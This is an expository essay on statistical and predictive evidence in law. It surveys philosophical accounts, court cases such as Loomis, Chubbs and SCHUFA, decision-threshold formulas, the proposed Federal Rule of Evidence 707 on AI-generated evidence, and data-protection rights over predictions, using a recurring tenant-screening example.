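Most people would reply that a bad neighbourhood influences its residents without compelling them. To answer this objection, Pundik suggests that criminal courts implicitly assume that no probability can be assigned to a free act. On this view, even someone who knew everything about a man hesitating outside a bank could not estimate the chance that he would freely choose to rob it. Pundik does not try to prove this assumption, only that it would justify excluding predictive evidence. He accepts the odd consequence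 that predictable habits, such as drinking coffee every morning, are not free in the relevant sense.

On this account, predictive evidence wrongs a person when someone uses it to blame them, usually for something in the past. A hospital may restrain Stephen because of his blotches, since it can do so without blaming him. Likewise, a landlord would not wrong Dana by using a rent forecast only to protect his income, but he would wrong her if he inferred from her earlier complaints that she had written the anonymous posts and then blamed her for them.

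*Generalisations, Causal Relationships, and Moral Responsibility* (Picinali, 2016) replies to an earlier version of the argument. Several influential philosophers deny that responsibility requires the freedom to do otherwise. Some think it is enough that a person can recognise moral reasons and act on them, which someone with a predictable character may be able to do.

Picinali also points out that a cause can work through a person's own choice. Even if 95% of people with some disease act violently, the disease may not be enough to make them do so, and each may still have chosen to act. A past offence and a later one may both come from the same beliefs and desires, which is hardly a reason to excuse either. His last objection, a procedural one, is that a judge deciding whether to admit the evidence under Pundik's scheme would have to decide whether the generalisation applied to the defendant,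 which is the jury's job.

Pundik's later claim that free acts have no probability answers the point about choice, but it makes his argument depend on a view of freedom that he acknowledges most theorists reject. He still presents a challenge to theorists who reject that view. Courts sometimes reduce an abuser's sentence because he was abused as a child. If they do so because the abuse partly caused his crimes, these theorists need to explain why a prosecutor may not use the same childhood as evidence that he committed them.

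### Predictors that people can foresee and avoid

Jorgensen's argument in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* does not depend on a theory of free will. A risk score is based on how often other people with similar features had some outcome. If the police search someone more often because of such a score, that person bears a burden because of what others did. Jorgensen thinks the often-cited right to be "treated as an individual" is really a right to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. Other people's actions do not weaken a person's claim against extra burdens, even when those people belong to the same demographic group.

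She derives three conditions for using a feature to predict crime. People must be able to control the feature deliberately. The authorities must be open about using it, so that people can avoid it or campaign against it. Finally, any extra burden that people cannot avoid must bring greater benefits to those same people.

These conditions rule out age, sex and race, which nobody chooses, and neighbourhood, income and education, which often reflect earlier injustice. They could allow a system to flag someone for buying a large quantity of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, because such a purchase is closely connected to bomb-making and most people can easily avoid it.

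Machine learning makes the conditions harder to meet. A model that searches a large database for unexpected correlations may attach a penalty to behavior that seemed harmless at the time. Jorgensen compares this to a retroactive law, because nobody could have known to avoid the behavior.

The usual argument for secrecy is that criminals would game a published list of predictors. Jorgensen answers that the risk depends on how closely a predictor is connected to the crime. For example, applicants who study for a law school admission test also get better at the reasoning that law school requires, so publishing the criterion does no harm. Gaming is a serious problem only when the connection is weak, and a weak connection is a poor reason to search or imprison someone.

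Jorgensen admits it is unclear whether the permitted features would predict street crime well enough to justify using them. She is more hopeful about white-collar crime, where the people under scrutiny are usually better off and extra scrutiny does them little harm. She limits her conclusions to criminal law, but they suggest which data Dana could fairly resent a landlord using. Dana could have avoided committing fraud, though perhaps she could not have foreseen its effect on a rent score, but she could do nothing about the payment records of other tenants her age.

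### Character evidence and *Buck v. Davis*

Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence restricts predictive evidence. It generally bars evidence of a person's character, or of other crimes, when its purpose is to show that the person acted in character on a particular occasion. For example, a prosecutor may not argue that a defendant robbed a bank because he is the sort of man who robs banks. The rule does allow evidence of other crimes to prove things such as motive, intent or identity, and Rule 414 makes an exception for evidence of earlier child molestation when the defendant is charged with child molestation.

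Pundik's argument fits the main rule well and gives him grounds to criticise the exception. He argues that if earlier offences help to prove guilt because they reveal a compulsion, they also suggest that the defendant was not free. Jorgensen's requirement of control explains the rule less well, because people can generally avoid committing crimes.

The rule against character evidence supports either of them less than it appears to. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that courts exclude relevant evidence of bad character mainly because juries give it too much weight, which is largely a concern about mistakes.

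*Buck v. Davis* (2017) better supports the idea that evidence can wrong someone whether or not it is accurate. It involved the same Texas question about future violence as *Barefoot*. Duane Buck's own lawyer called a psychologist who thought Buck was unlikely to be violent in prison, but who also treated being Black as a factor that increased the probability of violence. The jury sentenced Buck to death.

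The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to two that Buck's lawyer had failed him by presenting this evidence. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are". The decision did not depend on whether the psychologist's statistic was correct. It closely fits Jorgensen's requirement of control, since Buck could not have avoided being Black, but it does not settle whether a court may use other features that people do not choose, such as age.

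### A risk score and a DNA match

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a software prediction in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors linked to a drive-by shooting, denied taking part but admitted two lesser charges. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen his high score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a criminal record and an interview. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to an individualised sentence because it described people like him.

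The court conceded that COMPAS does not predict the specific likelihood that one offender will reoffend, but it upheld the sentence because the judge had other information about Loomis. It allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

- the company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how the program weighs its factors;
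- the scores use group data, and so identify groups of high-risk offenders rather than a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

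The second warning is close to what Loomis argued. Schmidt and colleagues doubt that knowing it helps a judge much, because an apparently objective number may make it hard to give other evidence its proper weight.

They classify the score as bare statistical evidence. Some people with high scores never reoffend, so if Loomis had gone on to live a blameless life, that would have needed no explanation. They add that a score determined by features a person cannot change gives that person no incentive to reform. They see little difference between using bare statistics to convict someone and using them to sentence someone, because the same person goes to prison either way.

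I don't fully agree with them on that last point, because a court that convicts someone asserts that the person did something, whereas a sentencing judge may only need to know how large a risk is.

 A rate among similar offenders bears more directly on the size of a risk, if it applies to him at all.

A federal appeals court was stricter about sentencing statistics that concerned the past. Jorgensen describes the case of Charles Shonubi, who smuggled heroin into the United States on eight trips. The trial court estimated the total by multiplying the amount found on him by eight. The appeals court wanted "specific evidence", so prosecutors presented figures on seizures at the same airport. The appeals court rejected those too, because they described drug trafficking in general rather than what Shonubi had carried.

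*People v. Chubbs* shows software producing a different kind of number. In 2012 police arrested Martell Chubbs for a murder committed in 1977, and the only evidence connecting him to it was DNA from the scene. A program called TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if the DNA came from Chubbs than if it came from an unrelated Black person. Schmidt and colleagues start from a pool of about 800,000 Black men in California at the time, any of whom might have left the DNA:

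(1 / 800,000) × (1.62 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2 × 10¹²

The odds that Chubbs was the source are then about two trillion to one. Oddly, even this might count as bare statistical evidence on Smith's account, because an extremely unlikely coincidence is still a coincidence.

Schmidt and colleagues avoid this result by treating the match as something to explain. If Chubbs left the DNA, a single chain of events accounts for the match. Otherwise, a stranger who happened to share Chubbs's profile left it. The first explanation is simpler and more coherent, and they argue that evidence normally supports whatever best explains it.

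The argument depends heavily on how unlikely a chance match is. The first company to analyse the DNA estimated that one Black person in 10,000 would match by chance. At that rate, about 80 men in the same pool would match, the probability that Chubbs was the source would fall to about 1.2%, and his guilt would no longer be the best explanation. So Schmidt and colleagues have not separated individualised evidence from probability as cleanly as Smith hoped to. They also assume that TrueAllele's figure is correct, although the program's owner kept the code secret and the defence could not test it properly.

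Thomson's account gives a simpler reason to treat the two programs differently. If Chubbs was guilty, his crime left the DNA that TrueAllele analysed, whereas COMPAS was estimating the likelihood of a future crime, which could not yet have left anything to analyse.

### Why this is not a division between past and future

Bare statistics can concern the past, as the taxi case shows, and Schmidt and colleagues argue that evidence about the future can be individualised. They imagine a mother who says that her son has spent years taking harder drugs, becoming less reliable and getting into more trouble with the law. If he suddenly stopped committing crimes, people would want an explanation, such as that he had found religion or a steady relationship.

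| | Bare statistical evidence | Individualised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Past event | Red Taxi's 75% share of the town's taxis | A video of the prisoner hitting the guard |
| Future event | Loomis's COMPAS score | The mother's account of her son's decline |

The mother's evidence is less secure than it appears in the table. Her account supports a prediction only because people in that condition tend to keep offending, which is a generalisation about other people. A clerk could enter the same drug use and arrests into a program like COMPAS, and the result would count as bare statistics. Schmidt and colleagues reply that someone who knows him well does more than fill in a list of variables. That may be true, but they concede that it does not make her prediction reliable.

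### Causal equal protection

If time does not determine which evidence is acceptable, the direction of causation might. Courts would then accept diagnostic evidence and refuse predictive evidence. Di Bello and colleagues think this distinction explains part of people's unease about profiles but cannot be the whole rule. Predictive evidence often helps a court understand what happened and why, so excluding all of it would be too restrictive.

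Diagnostic evidence can also be unfair. Suppose witnesses in a racist town always tell the truth, but agree to testify only against Black defendants. Their memories are traces of real crimes, but a defendant's race affects whether the court hears their testimony.

If a burglar leaves size 10 footprints, innocent people with size 10 feet run a risk of conviction that others do not, and hardly anyone would call that unfair. So the principle that all innocent people should face the same risk is also not enough to explain how accurate predictive evidence can wrong a person.

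Di Bello and colleagues therefore propose a principle called causal equal protection. A person's race, sex, class or other socially important characteristic should not, on balance, change the risk that a court makes a mistake about them. For an innocent defendant, the risk of conviction is:

R(a) = P(C = 1 | do(A = a), do(Y = 0))

C = 1 means that the court convicts, and Y = 0 means that the defendant is innocent. A is the characteristic, and a is its value (for example, 1 for poor and 0 for not poor). The principle requires that R(1) = R(0). The "do" means that the characteristic is set to a value in a causal model, as if someone had changed it, while everything it influences is allowed to change with it. Setting Y to 0 removes any effect the characteristic has on conviction through its influence on how likely a person is to commit the crime.

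One of their examples is a court that treats childhood exposure to violence as evidence of guilt. Suppose, with invented figures, that growing up poor raises the chance of such exposure from 10% to 30%. The court wrongly convicts 5% of innocent defendants who were exposed to violence and 1% of those who were not. The risks for an innocent defendant are then:

Poor: 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 1% = 2.2%

Not poor: 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.4%

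The court never considers poverty, but being poor still raises an innocent person's risk by more than half. This violates the principle even if people exposed to violence do commit more crimes. If neither poverty nor any similar characteristic affected who was exposed to violence, the court could use the same evidence without violating the principle.

The principle can also require a court to take race into account. Because of segregation, innocent Black people may live closer to high-crime areas, so honest witnesses may more often place them near a crime. Di Bello and colleagues would correct for this by giving the same testimony less weight against a Black defendant. An American court would probably object on constitutional grounds, and the size of the correction would depend on a causal model the two sides could dispute.

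They leave open whether the principle applies outside trials. For a rent score, the question would be whether growing up poor made a landlord more likely to turn away tenants who would in fact pay. Calibration cannot settle this, because it only compares each score with how often tenants with that score miss a payment.

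## The case for one standard based on probability and the cost of error

A court that refuses accurate evidence because of its source will make more mistakes. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, point out that courts readily accept an eyewitness who is only about 70% reliable at recognising a bus. Suppose a bus company, Blue Bus, is 70% likely to be responsible for each of 200 accidents, based on an eyewitness in 100 cases and on the company's share of the traffic in the other 100. If a court holds the company liable every time, it will be wrong about 30 times in each group. If it accepts only the eyewitnesses, about 70 people in the second group will lose good claims.

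On this view, a well-supported probability of 0.9 deserves the same weight whether it concerns a register entry, an inference or a forecast. How sure someone needs to be depends on what they plan to do and how much harm a mistake would cause.

### Legal probabilism

The theory behind this position is legal probabilism, which uses probability theory to weigh evidence and analyse verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to the mathematician Bernoulli in 1713, although systematic work on trial evidence began only around 1970. Its main tool is Bayes' theorem, which has a simple form for odds:

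odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Suppose the eyewitness calls 70% of blue buses blue, and also 30% of the others. Her likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. If Blue Bus runs half the buses in town, the odds before she testifies are even, and her testimony makes it 70% likely that the bus was blue. If the company runs only a fifth of them, the odds start at one to four, and the same testimony makes it about 37% likely. So a court needs the market share to judge how far to trust the witness, even though many people would refuse to rely on that statistic alone.

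Courts can do great harm when they handle probabilities badly. Sally Clark's two baby sons died in 1996 and 1998. At her trial in England, a paediatrician put the chance of one such death from natural causes at 1 in 8,543 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. The jury convicted her of murder, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict. Squaring the figure was wrong because a genetic or environmental cause could have affected both babies. The 1 in 73 million figure was also misleading by itself, because the jury had to compare two explanations and double murders of babies are rare too. It takes probability theory to explain what was wrong with the statistic that helped to convict Clark.

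### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Acting on the claim when it is false costs C1, and failing to act when it is true costs C2, both measured against making the right decision. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C1, and the expected cost of not acting is p × C2. Acting is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

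The probability threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. In a civil case where the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. Conversely, anyone who sets the threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt at 0.95 is treating a wrongful conviction as 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

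The same formula applies to Dana's landlord. Suppose an unwanted offer of budgeting help wastes $10, while failing to offer it to a tenant who then misses a payment costs $190. Suppose also that wrongly refusing someone a flat costs $3,000, mostly to the applicant, and letting it to someone who misses a payment costs $1,000.

| Decision | C1 | C2 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict a defendant, on Blackstone's ratio | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
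| Hold a defendant liable in a civil case | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Offer Dana optional budgeting help | $10 | $190 | 0.05 |
| Refuse Dana the flat | $3,000 | $1,000 | 0.75 |

If Dana has a 30% chance of missing a payment, the landlord should offer her the help but should not use the same prediction to refuse her the flat.

The formula is the same whether p is the probability that a record is correct or that a prediction will come true. Suppose the landlord's system finds the fraud conviction by searching for Dana's name, and there is a 70% chance that the entry refers to her rather than someone else with the same name. If the costs of error were the same as for missed rent, the landlord should not refuse her because of that entry, but he could refuse an applicant with a 90% chance of missing a payment.

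### Human judges generalise too

Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, asks why people would object to an algorithm deciding legal cases even if it were fair, transparent and accurate. Chiao attributes this objection to a powerful intuition that showing something is true of many people just like you is very different from showing that it is true of you. Chiao responds with the modest claim that courts always have some reason to want accurate verdicts.

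Chiao compares two bail hearings. In one, a program weighs an arrested person's age, sex and alleged offence, and the judge follows its advice to keep the person in jail. In the other, a judge looks at the person's age, sex, demeanour, alleged offence, criminal record, employment and drug problems, and reaches the same decision. The second judge is also generalising from other people. The main difference is that researchers have tested the program's generalisations, whereas the judge's come from personal experience.

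The intuition is strongest in the prison yard case, where 99 of 100 prisoners attacked a guard. Chiao suggests comparing what would happen if the court treated all hundred alike. Convicting them all produces one wrongful conviction, and acquitting them all produces 99 wrongful acquittals. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, as Blackstone's ratio implies, then acquitting everyone is almost ten times as bad as convicting everyone. Anyone who still wants to acquit must either consider a wrongful conviction much worse than that or have a reason unrelated to accuracy.

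The philosopher Georgi Gardiner offers such a reason, arguing that a court wrongs an innocent defendant if all it can say afterwards is "you win some you lose some". Chiao replies that the wrong lies in punishing an innocent person. Someone who spends years in prison because of a mistaken eyewitness has suffered no less than someone imprisoned because of a statistic, and nobody would expect their compensation to differ.

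Another objection is that the rule of law requires courts to check that the state has grounds for using its power against this particular person. But it also requires them to treat like cases alike, which means comparing people on a limited number of features and ignoring the rest.

Under Chiao's argument, a principle such as causal equal protection could still outweigh accuracy in some cases. The argument succeeds against a blanket refusal to use statistical judgments, but it is not enough to justify a single standard for everything.

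### Clinical and actuarial judgment

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well formulas and experts predicted outcomes such as reoffending and success in training. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such studies in 2000, covering predictions about health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Formulas did substantially better in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Most of the rest were close to a tie. More experience did not help the experts match the formulas.

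Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often, so they depart from the formula when they should not.

These findings are a good reason not to demand more of a risk score than of a psychiatrist's forecast, such as the testimony against Barefoot. They do not show that either is accurate enough to act on, or that a risk score is as reliable as a court register.

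### Courts that already rely on statistics

In *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, Ross (2021) rejects the common claim that courts never decide cases on statistics alone. In a "cold hit" case, police compare DNA from a crime scene with profiles already on file and find a match with someone they had no other reason to suspect. In the Irish case *Wilson v DPP* (2017), the expert put the chance that an unrelated person would share the profile at one in a billion. There was no other evidence, and the judges accepted that such a match can be enough to convict.

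Unlike a reoffending rate, however, DNA is also trace evidence, so the courts' acceptance of it is weak evidence that they would, or should, convict someone on such a rate.

Ross also argues that philosophers draw the wrong lesson from what individuals should believe. Suppose you find a file with DNA evidence that your new neighbour is almost certainly a serial killer. You can refuse to let him look after your children without believing outright that he is one. A court, however, must either convict or acquit. An AI system does not face that choice because it can report a probability.

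Ross does not want courts to decide every case according to statistical evidence. He would allow an acquittal in the prison yard case, because such cases are rare and a conviction might damage public confidence. He would also oppose convicting a woman of theft on the basis that women commit nearly all thefts of that kind, because repeated use of such statistics would oppress a whole group.

In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross discusses the people who lose when courts reject statistical evidence. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. It later caused cancer in some of their daughters, who could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed the daughters to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market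 shares. If the daughters' losses were $10 million, for example, a company with 30% of the market would pay $3 million. That is roughly the harm it caused, although some of the money would go to daughters whose mothers had taken another company's pills.

British workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, faced a similar problem. Many had worked for several negligent employers and could not prove whose asbestos had made them ill. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords held that a worker could recover damages from an employer who had materially increased the risk of the disease. Lord Bingham accepted that this might be unjust to some employers, but thought that denying the victims compensation would be much more unjust.

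These decisions support using statistics more than they support the threshold formula. The California court divided the damages in proportion to probability, much as English courts do with future losses. An employer in a case like *Fairchild* can be liable even if its asbestos probably did not cause the illness. The defendants in these cases had all been negligent, whereas the company in the blue bus case may have done nothing wrong.

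Demanding individualised evidence can also protect the powerful. Chiao gives the example of *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which a Black prisoner on death row in Georgia presented a study showing that people who killed white victims were far more likely to receive a death sentence. The US Supreme Court assumed the study was sound but ruled against him five to four, because the study did not show that any official had discriminated in his own case.

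### Why propensity evidence may weaken the law's incentives

In *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, Enoch and Fisher, who proposed the sensitivity account, argue that it explains why people distrust statistics but does not justify excluding them. In their view, the distrust is justified because relying on statistics affects people's decisions about whether to obey the law.

The threat of punishment deters someone only if committing the crime makes punishment more likely:

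deterrent effect = (chance of conviction if guilty − chance of conviction if innocent) × penalty

Suppose a man with an old burglary conviction is tempted to burgle again. With ordinary evidence, a court would convict him 40% of the time if he did it and 2% of the time if he did not, a gap of 38 percentage points. If courts also gave great weight to his record, the figures might be 60% and 30%. More burglars would go to prison, but the gap would shrink to 30 points, so he would have less to gain from not burgling. The gap is zero for a prisoner in the prison yard who expects the court to convict everyone present.

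DNA evidence does not have this effect, because someone who stays away from a crime scene leaves no DNA there. The argument can therefore explain why courts accept DNA statistics but resist some other kinds. It also gives a landlord a reason to prefer a score based on Dana's own payment history, which she can improve, over one based on her neighbours'.

Chiao doubts that the effect is usually large. Most people do not know what evidence courts accept, and many avoid assault or theft because they think it is wrong. A company that often appears in court is more likely to adjust its behaviour. Ross points out that incentives can also be a reason to accept statistical evidence. Employers had less reason to give asbestos workers showers when they expected that nobody could prove causation.

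A defender of the formula could count weaker deterrence as a cost of acting on statistics. But C1 would then be higher for market-share evidence than for eyewitness testimony, even if both made liability equally probable. The threshold would depend on the kind of evidence as well as its use, which the single standard was supposed to avoid.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

American rule-makers have considered a single reliability test for evidence from machines. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who calls an expert must show that the expert's methods are reliable. It is unclear whether the rule applies when nobody calls an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's observation that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

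In August 2025, the federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence from a witness. The party would have to satisfy Rule 702's four requirements by showing that the evidence:

- will help the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
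- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers. Apart from that exemption, it would have applied the same test to a facial recognition match and a forecast of reoffending. The rule against character evidence could still have excluded a perfectly reliable forecast, so the draft would not have created a single standard for all purposes.

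The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported it, arguing in *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707* that AI output often works like expert testimony. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) thought the rule would encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. A related worry was that parties would start offering AI evidence without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* that "the status quo already allows this."

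Most commentators also thought "machine-generated" was too broad, according to the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a new draft that covers only artificial intelligence. The draft keeps the four requirements but replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. It also requires advance notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system works.

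The new draft's explanatory note comes close to the probabilist view on one point. It says a court should usually exclude evidence if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. But an expert could still make it admissible by describing the system's training and showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to put the new draft out for comment, and reported the decision to its parent committee for a June meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether it needed a rule at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

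Bellin proposes treating AI statements as hearsay instead. Witnesses generally may not repeat what another person told them, and he would extend that restriction, with its usual exceptions, to repeating an AI system's output. The committee had doubted that hearsay rules would fit, because the remedy under those rules is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

### Whose costs, and whose probability?

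The threshold formula does not determine the cost of a mistake. Suppose $2,700 of the $3,000 cost of wrongly refusing Dana the flat falls on her and only $300 on the landlord, whose flat stands empty for a few days. If he counts only his own losses, his threshold is 300 / (300 + 1,000), or about 0.23, and Dana's 30% is now high enough for him to refuse her. Neither the evidence nor the formula has changed, so a single standard would do little to help Dana unless someone also required the landlord to count her losses.

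People disagree just as much about how bad each kind of error is in criminal cases. The philosopher Larry Laudan has suggested a lower standard of proof because people are more likely to be victims of a repeat offender than to be wrongly convicted. Others might think a wrongful conviction is 100 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which would put the threshold at 100/101, or about 0.9901, just high enough to acquit everyone in the prison yard. Chiao points out that treating a wrongful conviction as infinitely bad would mean never convicting anyone.

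The value of p can also be disputed. Dana's 30% might be 15% or 45% if the system compared her with a different group of tenants, and perhaps none of these figures is her own probability. Legal probabilists can use a range when the evidence does not support an exact number. A range of 15% to 45% would still justify offering Dana budgeting help at a threshold of 0.05, but not refusing her the flat at a threshold of 0.75. It would not settle the decision for a landlord who had set his threshold at 0.23, because that threshold falls inside the range.

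## The case for special safeguards on predictions

Dana can send the landlord the correct register entry if he refuses her because of a fraud conviction that belongs to another Dana, but if he refuses her because of her 30% score, she has no document to show that she would have paid. Many data protection specialists conclude that predictions need their own procedures, which should require whoever uses a prediction to justify it in advance, let the person it concerns contest it, and make it expire.

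### Four problems with predictions

In *The Prediction Society*, Matsumi and Solove (2025) complain that the laws that do address inferences treat them all alike. They argue that predictions raise four problems that other inferences mostly do not.

Matsumi and Solove call one problem with predictions fossilisation. A model learns from what happened to earlier people and applies the pattern to later ones. For example, a landlord's system that learned from tenants who lived through the closure of the town's main factory may keep predicting missed rent for factory workers after the jobs have returned. Matsumi and Solove worry most about models that preserve old bias and inequality in this way. But inferences about the past can have the same problem, since a program that attributes anonymous posts also learns from old data.

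A prediction also cannot be verified or falsified until the event happens, so the person it concerns cannot challenge it as false when it is made. Even after a year of paying on time, Dana could not refute the 30% figure without the records of many other tenants, which the landlord's supplier holds.

Solove adds on his blog, TeachPrivacy, that a correct prediction can leave out facts that matter. In the film *Minority Report*, psychics foresee a killing but not the killer's state of mind, which a court would need to know before calling the killing a crime. Similarly, a forecast that Dana will miss a payment does not show whether the cause will be a lack of money or a mistake by her bank.

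The third problem, pre-emptive intervention, arises when acting on a prediction prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. If the landlord refuses Dana, he never learns whether she would have paid the rent. This can hide very large errors. Suppose a system gives 400 applicants a 60% chance of missing a payment and another 600 a 10% chance, and the landlord refuses the 400. In fact, only 20% of them would have missed a payment, so he has turned away 320 people who would have paid, twice as many as the system predicted. But the system looks perfectly calibrated in his records, because 60 of the 600 people he accepted miss a payment, as predicted.

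Mukundan and colleagues describe the same gap in hiring, where employers mostly see the performance of the people they hired. A landlord with many flats could close the gap by accepting 20 of the 400 at random. If the scores were right, about 12 of the 20 would miss a payment, but in this example only about 4 would. He would lose some rent, and a landlord with a single flat could not run the experiment.

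Finally, a prediction can make itself come true. Suppose Dana has a 15% chance of missing a payment at a rent of $1,000 a month. The system predicts 30%, so the landlord charges her $1,200, and the higher rent raises her chance to 30%. If he treats similar tenants the same way, the scores will pass a calibration check, even though the tenants would have been much less likely to miss a payment at the ordinary rent.

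In a review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt summarised the remedies proposed in Matsumi and Solove's draft, which include scientific testing, rules for training data, a way to "escape" the consequences of unverifiable predictions, and an expiry date for predictions. An expiry date would be easy to apply to Dana's score, which covers one year. A landlord who finds it two years later should not use it. But expiry does little about fossilisation if the supplier calculates her next score from the same old patterns. Matsumi and Solove also accept that individual remedies cannot deal with the effects of prediction on society.

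### Do predictions about people make themselves true?

The philosopher Véliz makes a more sweeping version of the argument in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, a summary of her book *Prophecy* (2026). She holds that predictions are never facts, because facts can only be about what has already happened. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people changes expectations and tends to make the predicted events more likely. She thinks predictions about people become more accurate because someone is determining what those people will do, just as jailing a person makes it easy to predict where they will be tomorrow.

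This goes too far as a general claim. A researcher could predict which tenants will miss a payment, seal the list in an envelope and be largely right without influencing anyone. Making a prediction can also help prevent the predicted outcome, as one of Véliz's examples shows. Before their fight in 1971, Muhammad Ali predicted that he would beat Joe Frazier easily, which spurred Frazier to fight harder than ever and win. Her argument is much stronger when the person making the prediction also has power over the outcome, as a landlord who sets the rent does.

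### The right to reasonable inferences

In 2019, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences. They argue that EU law gives people a fair amount of control over the data they provide but little over the conclusions companies draw about them, which makes inferences "economy class" personal data. The right would cover high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify because they are predictions or opinions, and are used in important decisions.

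Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for it;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision in question;
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

A validation study could meet the last requirement without meeting the others. If the supplier calculated Dana's score from her friends' social media posts, the score might predict missed rent quite well but still rest on data that no landlord should use. Afterwards, Dana could challenge the inference as unreasonable, even though she could not prove the 30% figure false. She could point out that nobody had tested the system in her city, or send the landlord five years of rent receipts.

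The EU has not enacted this right. People in Dana's position have to rely on rights that legislators wrote mainly with records in mind.

### Can an opinion or a score be inaccurate?

As Hildebrandt notes, false information can be personal data under the GDPR. Opinions and assessments can be too, as long as they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland asked to see his script from an exam he had failed, and the EU Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data.

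The court said that a candidate such as Nowak cannot use data protection law to replace wrong answers with right ones, because the script is supposed to show what he knew on the day. The data would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up two scripts or lost some of the pages, or if the comments did not accurately record what the examiner thought. So the court treated the examiner's assessment as personal data but did not let the candidate have it changed just because he disagreed with it.

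The case arose under the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR takes a similar approach. Its accuracy principle requires organisations to correct or erase data inaccurate for the purpose they serve. People can also add a statement to incomplete data.

The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on profiling apply these rights to predictions. In their example, a doctor's computer places a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease. Even if the patient never develops heart disease, the profile is not necessarily inaccurate, because it described only a likelihood. The patient may still add a statement, for example with the results of a more advanced model that uses more detailed tests.

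On this reading, Dana could correct a wrong salary or another person's conviction recorded as hers, and the supplier would have to recalculate her score. She could also have the score corrected if the supplier had miscalculated it. But if the inputs were correct and the formula ran as designed, she could do little more than add her rent receipts to the file and hope the landlord read them.

### When a score counts as a decision

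The GDPR's restriction on decisions made solely by software gives people another way to challenge a score. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. She asked the agency to give her access to her data and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how its method worked, but kept the weights secret. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

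The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation, since the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency would have had no duty to explain it under these rules.

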